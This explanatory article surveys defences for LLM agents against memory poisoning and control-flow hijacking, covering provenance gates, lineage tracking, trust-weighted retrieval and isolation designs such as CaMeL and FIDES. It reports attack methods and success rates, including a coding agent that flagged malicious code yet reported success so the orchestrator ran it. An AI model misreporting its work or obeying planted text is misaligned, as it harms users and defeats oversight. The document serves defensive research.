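Here $q$ is a claim in memory $m$, and $\mathrm{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support it. The claim gets no more authority than the least trusted of those observations. So if a note combines a user's message with a web page, the page's claims stay external unless a recorded approval raises their authority.

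Both the record and the gate are necessary. Attacks on one set of synthetic tasks succeeded 100% of the time when the text of the note included its source but there was no gate, the same rate as with no defence. A gate without reliable provenance stopped every attack on those tasks but also every legitimate action. With both, no attack succeeded and every confirmed action went ahead.

That perfect score is partly due to the test's design. Every legitimate high-risk action had a recorded confirmation and no attack did, so the gate only had to read the records correctly. The results with damaged records are more informative. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when 10% of confirmations were forged, and 11.2% of the time when 10% of risk labels were lowered. When 20% of entries lacked provenance, no attack succeeded, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4%.

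### Tracking ancestry through several notes

An agent may summarise a page, later summarise the summary, and act on the result months afterwards. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that tracks a memory entry through all these steps. The system signs each entry and records it in a log that nobody can rewrite undetected. Signatures alone stopped only one of three simulated attacks.

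MemLineage therefore also keeps a graph that links each new entry to the entries in the model's context when it was written. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly the older entry influenced the new one. Trust runs from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. The system then computes

$$\mathrm{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\;\mathrm{trust}(p)$$

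where $P_c$ contains the parents of entry $c$, and the bracket equals 1 if a link's weight is above the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. In other words, the new entry is only as trusted as its least trusted strong parent. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any chain of summaries in which every link is above the threshold.

The weights are hard to set correctly. The simplest method gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1, which preserves the label but also taints notes that the untrusted entry did not influence. Another method uses a language model to estimate the influence. If its estimates start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% at each step, the fifth link has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$. With a threshold of 0.3, the label disappears at that link, and MemLineage by default treats an entry with no strong parent as trusted.

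Ouyang and Hou report this weakness and offer a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent. It also blocks actions based on a legitimate reminder that the user saved directly, unless the user confirms it again.

The full system stopped all three simulated attacks, but those tests used scripted behaviour instead of a live model, so they mainly confirm that the code follows its rules. In small live tests, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the attacker's call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, the attacker's call did not go through for either model.

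### Capping trust by source

Sometimes the agent has to decide between contradictory claims. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory that stores a probability for each competing value, such as two account numbers for one supplier. Every new statement gets a reliability score:

$$r = \min(\text{provenance}, \text{content})$$

The provenance score depends on the channel, and the content score depends on how confident the statement sounds. Hesitant wording can lower the result, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's limit. The limit matters because Singh's content scorer gave confidently worded false claims an average reliability of 0.96.

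With two competing values, each statement multiplies the odds of its value by $r/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the trust assigned to the statement. For a channel whose trust is capped at 0.2, that factor is at most one quarter, so repeating a claim lowers its odds. In simulations, 50 false statements from such a channel never overturned a value supported by four trusted statements, while a memory that stored the majority value switched to the false one every time. The protection holds for channels with trust up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

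The same arithmetic also weakens honest sources. When true corrections arrived through a channel limited to 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The cap also failed completely when a trusted tool passed on the attacker's claim and the memory gave that claim the tool's trust level. Tracing the claim back to its origin fixed this in the simulation, but Singh leaves a working implementation to future work.

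### What the proof of origin-bound authority covers

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, June 2026) proposes the most formal design, TMA-NM. It lists three ways an untrusted origin can disappear: the agent summarises the content, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted entries seem to confirm one another. In TMA-NM, summaries and tool outputs inherit the lowest trust of anything that went into them, and repeated untrusted claims don't count as confirmation.

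An untrusted value can still cause a consequential action if two independent trusted sources, such as a company register and a bank, confirm it, or if the user authorises that exact action with a single-use approval. Louck checks that no untrusted entry causes such an action in any other way.

Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. This one had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. The checks produced three results:

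- A gate that decides from an entry's content, or from a link derived from that content, can be fooled. The checker found a short sequence in which the agent saves untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- If the system doesn't record the origin when it saves an entry, the property fails.
- With origins recorded and the two exceptions in place, the property holds in all 3,270 reachable states.

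Louck also used the checker to confirm that no single step can break the property, even from states the system would never reach. Louck argued by hand, without a machine-checked proof, that the result extends to any number of entries and sessions.

All of this assumes that the software labels every source correctly, that the confirming sources really are independent and that the attacker doesn't control the user's approvals. Several problems lie outside the proof:

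- **Answers.** The agent can still repeat a false memory in a reply, because the property only concerns consequential actions.
- **Compromised sources.** One compromised trusted source isn't enough for an attack, but with two independent ones compromised, 67% of attacks succeeded in Louck's test.
- **Tracing values.** A real system has to work out which memory a payee or address came from. One of Louck's supporting studies used text matching for this, which a disguised value could evade. The model might also assemble a value from several fragments.
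- **Shared memory.** The threat model leaves out memory that several agents share.

The "Summarize with AI" buttons point to another gap, since a label based on the channel would mark their request as the user's own.

In tests on eight models, TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts through each of the three laundering routes, while 68% of attempts succeeded against an undefended agent. A lineage defence let through 47%, but Louck wrote that version, and it allows an action when the ancestry is unclear. A stricter version stopped laundering through summaries, but 74% of attacks through trusted tools still succeeded. The first theorem doesn't rule out lineage tracking in general, since a system can record what the model retrieved without looking at the text. Louck accepts that a lineage scheme tied to origins would work, and counts it as a form of TMA-NM.

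### When false memories affect answers

Gates on actions do little to protect users from wrong answers to their questions. *Utility Under Attack*, from August 2026, measured this harm with LongMemEval, an established benchmark that hides the evidence for each question in about 50 sessions of chat history.

The study used 120 of the benchmark's questions. For each, a language model invented a plausible false answer and wrote three short, ordinary-looking exchanges that stated it and used the question's key words. This added 360 false memories, about 1.2% of the total. The memory system, Aegis, labelled them as untrusted and the genuine conversations as internal. For each question, Claude Sonnet 5 received the 15 highest-ranked memories and was told to rely only on those and to decline if they didn't contain the answer.

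Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The false memories made up 20% of the retrieved material, so all three reached the model for every question. Aegis's content screen had refused none of the 360 false memories, but in a larger run it refused 109 genuine exchanges after flagging them as possible leaks of passwords or keys. The screen's language-model stage lets it catch 83.2% of indirect injections but raises its false-alarm rate on harmless texts full of suspicious words from 1.5% to 3.5%.

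That left the ranking. Aegis adds a bonus for trusted sources to each memory's similarity score:

$$\mathrm{score} = w_s \cdot \mathrm{similarity} + w_t \cdot \mathrm{trust} + \text{other terms}$$

Trust is 0.7 for internal memories and 0 for untrusted ones. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory ranks higher when its advantage in similarity exceeds $0.7\,w_t/w_s$, where $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the weights for trust and similarity. Aegis shipped with weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, which give a margin of 0.175. The false memories resembled the questions so closely that their advantage was 0.32, so the trust bonus made no detectable difference. Changing the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity widened the margin to 0.544.

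| Memories | Trust weight | Accuracy | Questions with a false memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no poison | no effect | 85.0% | 0% |
| With poison | 0 | 30.0% | 100% |
| With poison | 0.15 | 31.7% | 87% |
| With poison | 0.35 | 47.5% | 2% |
| With poison, some harmless memories also untrusted | 0 | 31.7% | 100% |
| With poison, some harmless memories also untrusted | 0.35 | 70.0% | 0% |
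| No poison, true evidence untrusted | 0 | 85.8% | n/a |
| No poison, true evidence untrusted | 0.35 | 4.2% | n/a |

In the first four rows, only false memories were labelled untrusted, so the label alone identified them. The next two rows correct this by also labelling harmless memories, 18.7% of the total, as untrusted. Ranking by provenance still helped, but the 70.0% overstates how much. None of those harmless memories contained evidence for the answers, so ranking them lower also reduced distractions.

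The last two rows show the opposite case, in which the true evidence came from an untrusted channel. With the higher weight, the model received none of that evidence for any question. An untrusted memory that matches the question perfectly scores 0.45 from similarity, and an internal one beats it with a similarity of only about 0.46, so fifteen moderately relevant internal memories are enough to keep it out. In the original poisoned set, the same weight still let in some false memories, about 1.3 of the 15 per question, probably because they matched the questions more closely than real evidence does.

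Attack success rate would not have shown this failure, because the memory had become almost useless with no attacker present. An empty memory would also score 0%. The study therefore reports how much of the original accuracy remains, which was 35% for the undefended memory and 56% with the higher weight. When the true evidence was shut out, 96.2% of the answers were refusals, which are easier for a user to notice than confident false answers.

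*Utility Under Attack* concludes that no weight on this kind of bonus is usable. The arithmetic makes that plausible, but the study tested only two nonzero weights, on one memory system and with one answering model. The attack was also more targeted than "1.2% of the memories" suggests, because each question had its own three false statements. A real attacker would have to guess what the user will ask.

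### The cost of a gate on six models

In *Ask, Forget, Repair* (November 2026), Motwani tested how much of the protection comes from the model, how much comes from the software, and what drawbacks it has. Each of six models worked as an office assistant for 60 simulated sessions, repeated with five random variations. In each run, the user stated 20 details, such as a supplier's account number, and 15 more legitimate details appeared only in outside documents. Another 30 documents carried planted values or instructions.

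Motwani compared three setups: no defence, source labels that the model could see but could ignore, and source labels that software enforced. When software enforced the labels, an untrusted memory couldn't start an action without the user's confirmation. The simulated user wrongly approved a planted value one time in ten. The usefulness figures come from separate runs without planted items and give the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

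| Model | Attack success: no defence | Labels | Enforced | Completed alone: no defence | Labels | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
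| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were nearly enough to stop poisoning in four models. When a model had both a trusted and an untrusted value and used one, it always used the trusted one. When the only value available for an action was untrusted, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used it, but Llama did in 347 of 349 cases. A developer who relies on labels therefore depends on how the current model behaves, which an update could change.

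Enforcement made the result depend on the user instead. If the simulated user approved half of the bad confirmation requests, attack success with Llama rose to 15%. Attack success stayed at zero with Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku because these models never proposed the planted values.

All six models ended up at 86% because of how the workload was built. Each run had 105 requests that depended on a known detail, and 15 of them (about 14%) required an exchange with the user, one for each legitimate outside detail. The agent then kept the detail as the user's own statement and didn't have to ask again, so the burden grows with the number of outside facts the agent relies on, not the number of requests. The cautious models asked the user themselves, while Llama kept proposing the untrusted value and triggered about ten confirmation prompts per 100 requests.

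With the cautious models, labels alone were more annoying than enforcement because the software sometimes merged a user's answer with an untrusted note on the same topic and marked the result as untrusted, so the model asked again. With Gemini, 80 of 155 questions were about something the user had already supplied. Enforcement avoided this by never merging trusted and untrusted entries. Motwani also reports a more extreme result from *When Memory Becomes Authority*, where giving each merged memory the most restrictive label of its sources cut task success to about 5%.

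Provenance also made repair much easier. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. Labels allowed all the planted items saved to memory to be removed, whereas 67% to 93% remained with no defence because the agent's notes didn't record their source. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories were also lost, but some probably would be, because all notes written after reading a document in the same session shared its label.

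The attacks were simple and fixed, so a determined attacker might succeed more often, especially by making confirmation requests look convincing. The simulated user always knew the right answer, so the defense looks less burdensome than it would be in an office where somebody has to look up the answer.

### Useful facts from untrusted sources

The main objection to provenance-based defences is that much of the information an agent needs comes from untrusted sources. Suppliers send their own account details, customers change their delivery dates, and most research relies on strangers' web pages. Motwani cites a study by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering memories by source cut legitimate actions from 93% to 53%.

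One response, used by PPMF and MemLineage, is to restrict actions but not recall. The assistant can then summarise a supplier's email without permission, but needs permission to make a payment. This works well for tasks that only produce information, as long as the user knows where the information came from. It doesn't protect a user who reads a false account number in the summary and makes the payment themselves.

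Another response is to trust an outside value once trusted sources confirm it. When Louck removed this option, attacks still failed, but the rate of completed tasks fell from 96% to 77%. Confirmation depends on good evidence, though. A user who checks a new account number against the email it came from will approve the fraud. Calling a number already on file would be a better check, but Louck leaves open how often routine actions have two independent sources.

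Finer tracking can also reduce the number of refusals. Ouyang and Hou simulated 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together. A gate that reacted to any untrusted material in the context refused all 13, while one that checked the source of each value completed 9 and kept out every value the attacker had supplied. For example, if a planted note changed the recipient of a payment, this gate could take the recipient from a trusted bill instead. It still refused when the only evidence came from outside, which is the case the objection is about.

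For answers, *Utility Under Attack* proposes a quota in place of a ranking bonus. The quota would limit how many places in the model's context untrusted memories could fill, but keep some open to them, so a supplier's email would remain available even when many trusted memories compete with it. Nobody has tested this in the study's setting, and a planted email could also take one of the open places, so the model would still have to choose which email to rely on.

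## What is control-flow hijacking?

In control-flow hijacking, an attacker changes which tools an agent calls, or the order in which it calls them. This can make the agent take an extra action or skip a safety check. The attack targets the agent's plan, whereas a provenance gate checks a single action, such as a payment, against the memories behind it. The attacker's text can reach the agent through a web page, another agent or the agent's own memory.

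### Recognising it in the record of tool calls

The software around an agent can log every tool call. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, write such a record as

$$\tau = ((t_1, \alpha_1), \ldots, (t_L, \alpha_L))$$

where $t_i$ is the tool in step $i$ and $\alpha_i$ contains its arguments, such as a recipient or an amount. One of their examples is a payment agent that should check the risk, verify the user, make the payment and log it, in that order. Hijacking can show up in its record in three ways:

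- The record contains a tool that is forbidden for the task.
- A required step is missing, for instance because the agent paid without verifying the user.
- The steps are in the wrong order, for instance because the agent verified the user after paying.

Whether a tool is forbidden depends on the task. An email assistant needs to send mail when the user asks for a reply, but not when the user asks for a summary. A list of forbidden tools also misses an extra call to a permitted one. If the user asks the assistant to forward an invoice to the accounts department and it also forwards the invoice to a stranger, both calls use the same permitted tool. The tester therefore has to compare the whole sequence of calls with the plan.

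A tester can't tell from the record why the agent departed from the plan. Models also skip steps by mistake, so the tester needs comparison runs without the attack. Some tasks have no complete plan to compare with. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which the agent may choose its next action based on what it finds, for example by following a configuration file. In such tasks, the user may want the agent to change its plan.

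### When only an argument changes

In a data-flow attack, the agent makes the planned calls in the planned order, but with a value the attacker supplied. The table shows four possible records for the request to find a supplier's latest invoice and forward it to accounts.

| Record | What happened |
|---|---|
| Search, forward to accounts | The agent followed the plan |
| Search, forward to accounts, forward to a stranger | Control-flow hijacking: the agent made an extra call |
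| Search, forward to a stranger | Data-flow attack: only the recipient changed |
| Search, forward to accounts, with a false bank account number in the invoice | Data-flow attack: only the content changed |

The invoice reaches a stranger in both the second and the third row. A data-flow attack can therefore do as much damage as control-flow hijacking, but a check on the sequence of tools would catch only the attack in the second row. Data-flow attacks also don't need an explicit malicious instruction, as *SPA* (2026) notes, because a plausible false value is enough.

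The distinction works best when each tool does one narrow thing. If an agent has a tool that runs any program, whether the agent reads a file or deletes it depends on the argument, and the record would show the same tool either way.

### Where Microsoft's and OWASP's categories differ

Microsoft's 2025 category of agent flow manipulation also covers tampering with the agent framework or the network. However, Bryan and colleagues expect it mainly in multi-agent systems, while control-flow hijacking can just as well affect a single assistant.

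Goal hijacking, which Microsoft added in 2026, concerns the agent's final goal. The 2025 white paper had already distinguished "agent misalignment", in which the agent pursues a purpose that the user or developer didn't want, from "agent action abuse", in which the original intent remains and the attacker's is added to it. An unrequested forwarding step fits "agent action abuse" better, so it is a doubtful case of goal hijacking.

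OWASP's agent goal hijack is wider. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes data theft, manipulated outputs and hijacked workflows. Snyk's *Agent goal hijack* emphasises that the attack affects behaviour over several steps, whereas traditional prompt injection alters a single output. The US standards institute NIST uses an even broader term, "agent hijacking", for attacks in which malicious instructions in data lead an agent to complete a different and potentially harmful task.

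Taken literally, the definitions sort four cases as follows:

| Case | Control-flow hijacking | Agent flow manipulation | Goal hijacking (Microsoft) | Agent goal hijack (OWASP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant forward private mail in addition to its task | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the network so that the system skips an approval agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
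| A web page makes the assistant favour one supplier, using its normal searches | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An invoice contains a false account number | No | No | No | No |

Testing only for changed goals could miss the second case, and testing only the sequence of calls would miss the third. None of the four categories clearly covers the false account number, so a design review needs a separate entry for data-flow attacks.

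### How it arises between agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced the term "control-flow hijacking" for attacks on systems of several agents. Many of these systems have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and decides after each step which one acts next. It uses both the content the other agents produce and their metadata, such as error messages and progress reports.

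An attacker can exploit the metadata. Suppose a reading agent opens a hostile page whose text resembles an error report. The reading agent passes the text on, and the orchestrator treats it as a trusted agent's account of what has to happen next. The orchestrator may then call an agent the task never required. The reading agent has become a confused deputy, even though it only reported what it found.

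In the main test, a hostile web page led systems built with three open-source frameworks to run malicious code. The reported success rates, averaged over models, ranged from 45% to 64% across five ways of coordinating the agents. The plain means of the per-model rates are higher, from 49% to 77%. Three earlier prompt-injection templates almost never worked. The attack is still delivered by indirect prompt injection, in the usual broad sense, but it targets the coordination between agents.

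The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o show why safe individual agents don't guarantee a safe system. When a user directly asked systems using GPT-4o to run malicious code, they never did. With the hostile page, they ran it in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. In some runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added a warning to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then gave the order to run the code.

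One of the five systems called its agents in a fixed order, and the attack worked there too. A fixed order isn't enough to prevent hijacking if the agents can still choose their own tools.

These were 2024 models. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) tested newer ones and compared a single agent with a group of seven, keeping the task, model and tools the same. The user asked for a purchase and told the system to look online for known fixes if something went wrong. Checkout failed, and a forum post with a false fix led agents to upload the user's session data to an attacker's site.

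With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded in 58% of runs against the group and 6% against the single agent. The group also did worse with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (75% vs. 53%) and GPT-5.4 (67% vs. 58%). It did better with GPT-5.2 (47% vs. 75%), but not because its agents noticed the attack. In most failed attacks on the GPT groups, an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool, which would also have made a legitimate task fail.

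Extra safety instructions brought the rate to zero on three of the four models for the single agent, but on only one model for the group. Malla and Siby suggest that each agent in a group sees too little of the context to recognise the problem early. The user also made the attack easier by telling the system to act on advice from strangers.

The other relevant attack makes two agents hand a task back and forth until the run crashes. It requires more than one agent but no forbidden tool. It succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4, but never with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The crash depends partly on how the framework, CrewAI, handles unfinished hand-overs, so a different framework might fail in another way or recover.

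*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured attacks on coordination in a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. Attacks that sent tasks to the wrong agent succeeded in 32% of attempts. The rate was 26% for attacks that made an agent request work outside the intended chain, and 24% for those that kept a compromised process from ending. Each rate is the highest among three older models, so these results are weak evidence about a typical current system.

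### Hijacking through memory

All of these attacks work within one task. Xu, Zhu and colleagues studied whether a harmful preference in an agent's memory could change its tool calls in later tasks. Their testing framework, MemFlow, has two stages:

1. **Storage.** The agent receives a message with the harmful preference, and MemFlow checks whether the preference enters memory.
2. **Effect.** The agent gets a harmless task, and MemFlow checks the record of tool calls for a violation.

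MemFlow counts a stored preference as a successful attack only if it changes the tool calls in a harmless task. In most tests, it also clears the conversation history between the two stages, so the agent can know about the preference only from memory.

The main tests covered GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model ran in two popular agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, with 36 tools chosen from each framework's public collection.

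| Test | Success rate across the six combinations |
|---|---|
| The agent uses the forbidden tool | 97.2–100% |
| The agent skips or reorders required steps | 52.8–69.4% |
| One preference affects several kinds of task | 97.2–100% |
| The effect persists over a long series of tasks | 100% |
| The effect returns after the user asks for the safe tools | 100% |

The agents made none of these errors when their memory was empty or held a harmless preference. The empty memory is the more useful control because the harmless preference was an instruction to always use the safe tool, so any violations under it would have been surprising.

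The paper's summary says that "in general over 90% of trials" are vulnerable, but its tables give an average of 63% for the order of steps. The introduction gives a range of 91.7% to 100% for tool choice, but the lowest figure in the main results is 97.2%. The 91.7% figure comes from a separate test in which the harmful preference was one of 101 memories.

In the last row of the table, the user's correction stayed in the conversation and didn't change the harmful preference in memory, so the agent went back to that preference in every trial. Telling an agent to behave differently is therefore no substitute for deleting the memory entry.

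### What the paired tools mean for real agents

To test tool choice, Xu, Zhu and colleagues gave every tool a duplicate with the same function and labelled one version safe and the other risky. The agent could therefore obey the harmful preference and still complete the user's task. Real agents often face a harder choice because the attacker's tool does something the user didn't ask for, so the model may refuse or the user may notice.

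Some real systems have overlapping tools. An agent might be able to read a file with either a restricted file reader or an unrestricted command line, or send a document through either a company account or a private one. The results are most relevant to these systems, and the simplest remedy is to remove the riskier tool. Labeling tools as risky helped little in the tests, since the agents chose them anyway.

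The agent's instructions also helped the attack. The base prompt told the agent to read its memory and follow the user's stored preference. In the printed examples, the harmful preference arrives as the user's own message, and the agent has a special tool for saving it. An agent that obeys under these conditions is doing much of what its developer asked. Removing a sentence that let preferences outrank the default guidelines lowered the rate only slightly, to between 94.4% and 100%, but the base prompt still told the agent to follow stored preferences.

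When Yang and colleagues planted instructions through a tool result, agents that retrieved them obeyed at most about a quarter of the time. The near-perfect rates in MemFlow are therefore better evidence about attacks that pass as the user's own wishes, such as those using the "Summarize with AI" buttons, than about instructions in a stranger's email.

The test of order is closer to a real risk, since many businesses require checks before a payment. Its lower rates suggest that models give up such checks less readily than they swap one tool for its duplicate. Even so, the agent had a setting for a faster workflow that it could save as a preference. A developer could leave out this setting and write the payment tool so that it can't run until the checks are complete.

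### Separating rules from preferences

Xu, Zhu and colleagues also tested a defence against the tool-choice attack. It keeps the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate stores. A stronger version adds an instruction that the rules always take priority. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Framework and model | One store | Two stores | Two stores and priority for rules |
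|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 2.8 |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 63.9 |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2 | 94.4 | 5.6 |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 94.4 | 58.3 |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Separate stores alone achieved little, because the model still received both texts and could follow either. The priority instruction helped a lot in three combinations and not at all in one. Claude's rate was about twenty times as high in LlamaIndex as in LangChain, so developers can't assume that a result in one framework will hold in another, even with the same model.

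According to the paper's introduction, more than half of the trials still show over 85% deviation with the mitigation. This is true of separate stores alone, where five of the six combinations exceed 85%, but only one does when the priority instruction is added. When the full defence failed, the model had often been given both the rule and the preference and followed the preference anyway. The defence still depends on the model's judgement, and these tests don't show that it protects the order of steps.

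### Why the two categories overlap

Control-flow hijacking is defined by what harmful content does to the agent's actions, unlike memory poisoning, which is defined by where the content is and how long it stays there. One incident can fit both descriptions, as when the planted note in the white paper's example "adds an additional email step to the workflow".

Either failure can also happen without the other. The hostile web page in the test by Triedman and colleagues changed the agents' actions without entering a lasting memory. A false delivery date in memory can lead to wrong answers for months without changing any tool calls.

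The overlap also gives developers two places to stop the same attack. When MemFlow summarised messages before saving them, the share of harmful preferences that entered memory fell from nearly all to between 61% and 64%. But every preference that entered still changed the agent's choice of tool. A control on memory reduces the number of harmful entries, and a control on tool calls is needed to stop the rest.

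## How does control-flow isolation work?

Ordinary code can set limits on an agent's tool calls that the model can't change. Bryan and colleagues call this "control flow control" and recommend it to developers. They attribute many failure modes to unintended access to an agent's abilities, and they ask for deterministic safeguards, which always give the same result in the same situation. These safeguards should ensure that security checks run and that key agents take part, and should limit which tools and data the agent can use in certain circumstances.

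In the email assistant, such code could withhold the sending tool when the user has asked only for a summary. A hidden instruction to forward mail would then fail, even if the model tried to follow it. Bryan and colleagues warn that each limit also takes away some of the freedom that makes an agent useful, and they leave the developer to decide how much to restrict it.

In its 2026 revision, Microsoft applies the same idea to human approval and calls for a deterministic rule for when the agent must consult the user. Its testers had bypassed approval partly by manipulating systems that made this decision probabilistically.

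These limits work best when the developer knows in advance which tools a task needs. If the user asks the assistant to reply to a supplier, the sending tool has to be available, and a hidden instruction in the supplier's email could make the assistant misuse it. Research designs are therefore stricter and keep untrusted content away from the planner, the model that decides what the agent does.

### Two models and a controller

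The software developer Simon Willison proposed an early version of this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). His version divides the agent into three parts. The planner, which he calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

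Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The planner asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as a variable, `VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches it but doesn't show the text to the planner.
3. The planner asks for a summary of `VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `VAR2`.
5. The planner asks the controller to display `VAR2` to the user.

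If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may write a strange summary, but it has no tool for deleting anything. The planner has a deletion tool but never receives the instruction.

Willison lets the planner see an answer from the quarantined model only if the controller can verify that it belongs to a fixed set, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice". Free text must stay in a variable because it could carry an attack to the planner.

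Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection. It also treats everything the user types as trustworthy, so hostile text that a user pastes into a request bypasses the quarantine.

Two years later, the design turned out to have another weakness, which data-flow attacks exploit. For example, suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Hidden text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The planner then sends the document to the attacker without processing the address itself.

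### A plan written as a program

Researchers at Google DeepMind described this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". In CaMeL, the planner writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to confirm receipt of the latest invoice to the contact named in it, the program might look like this:

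```
invoice = latest_email(subject="invoice")
contact = quarantined_model("Find the contact address", invoice)
send_email(to=contact, body="We have received your invoice.")
```

The planner writes these lines before the agent opens any mail, so the invoice can't add a fourth line. A custom interpreter then runs the program and tracks which variables each variable came from. Here it records that `contact` came from `invoice`, which came from outside.

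The interpreter uses this record at every tool call. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes capabilities as tags on each variable that can show its source and who may read it. A policy might always let the agent fetch mail but let it send mail only to trusted recipients. If the contact's address is on a trusted list, the email goes out. Otherwise, the system can ask the user.

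CaMeL's fixed program prevents an attacker from adding tool calls, and its policies restrict what a corrupted value can do as an argument to a planned call. Without a policy on recipients, the program above would still send a message to whatever address the quarantined model returned.

Dividing the work between two models also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be smaller and could run on the user's computer. The company that hosts the planner would then never see the user's mail. However, someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this among its limitations and states that prompt injection is "not fully solved".

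### Labels and variables

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers also introduced in 2025, lets the planner choose one step at a time and relies on data labels for protection. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

When the agent derives new data $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the system computes the new label as

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

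The symbol $\sqcup$, called a join, gives the least strict label that is at least as strict as both labels being combined. For integrity, the result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, as with memory provenance. For confidentiality, only people who may read both sources may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chen can read one document and Ben, Chen and Dora can read another, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of the two.

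Before each tool call, ordinary code compares these labels with the tool's policy. As Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the rule, the call may go ahead if

$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \ \text{ for every argument } i$$

Here $\ell$ is the label of the context in which the planner chose the call, and $\ell_i$ is the label of argument $i$. The policy values $\pi_f$ and $\pi_i$ are the most restrictive labels that the tool accepts for the context and for argument $i$, respectively, and $\sqsubseteq$ means "no more restrictive than".

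Two policies cover most cases:

- **Trusted action.** A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the planner chose it in a trusted context. The policy can also require particular arguments to be trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

Tools that send data need to satisfy only one of these policies, so a user can deliberately share a private document with someone new. For the same reason, a hidden instruction might still get the agent to send a document to a colleague who already has access to it.

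With labels alone, a single email from a stranger entering the planner's context would make the whole context untrusted, and the agent could no longer take consequential actions. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted results into variables and showing the planner only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it. It can also inspect the variable, but then the context becomes untrusted and the policies restrict what the agent can do next.

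CaMeL's planner runs once, so it cannot revise its plan after seeing a result, while the FIDES planner runs again at every step with the full history. Rerunning the planner can use far more tokens. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts both systems to computer use, FIDES added 29.6 times the undefended agent's tokens and CaMeL added 1.88 times.

### Three emails and a Slack message

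The FIDES paper explains the role of variables with a task in which a user asks an assistant to read the top three emails in the mailbox and send them to someone as a Slack message. A tool call counts as safe if the planner chose it using only input from trusted sources.

A **basic planner** makes two calls, one to read the emails and one to send the message. It chooses the first call based only on the user's request. By the time it chooses the second, its context contains the text of three emails, any of which could have influenced the choice. The second call is therefore unsafe under this rule, even if no email contains an attack and the planner does exactly what the user wanted.

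A **variable-passing planner** makes the same two calls, but the first returns only the name of a variable. The planner then chooses to send a message with that variable as its content, and the system inserts the untrusted text afterwards. Both choices therefore depend only on the request and the variable's name, not on the text, although the text still determines what the message contains.

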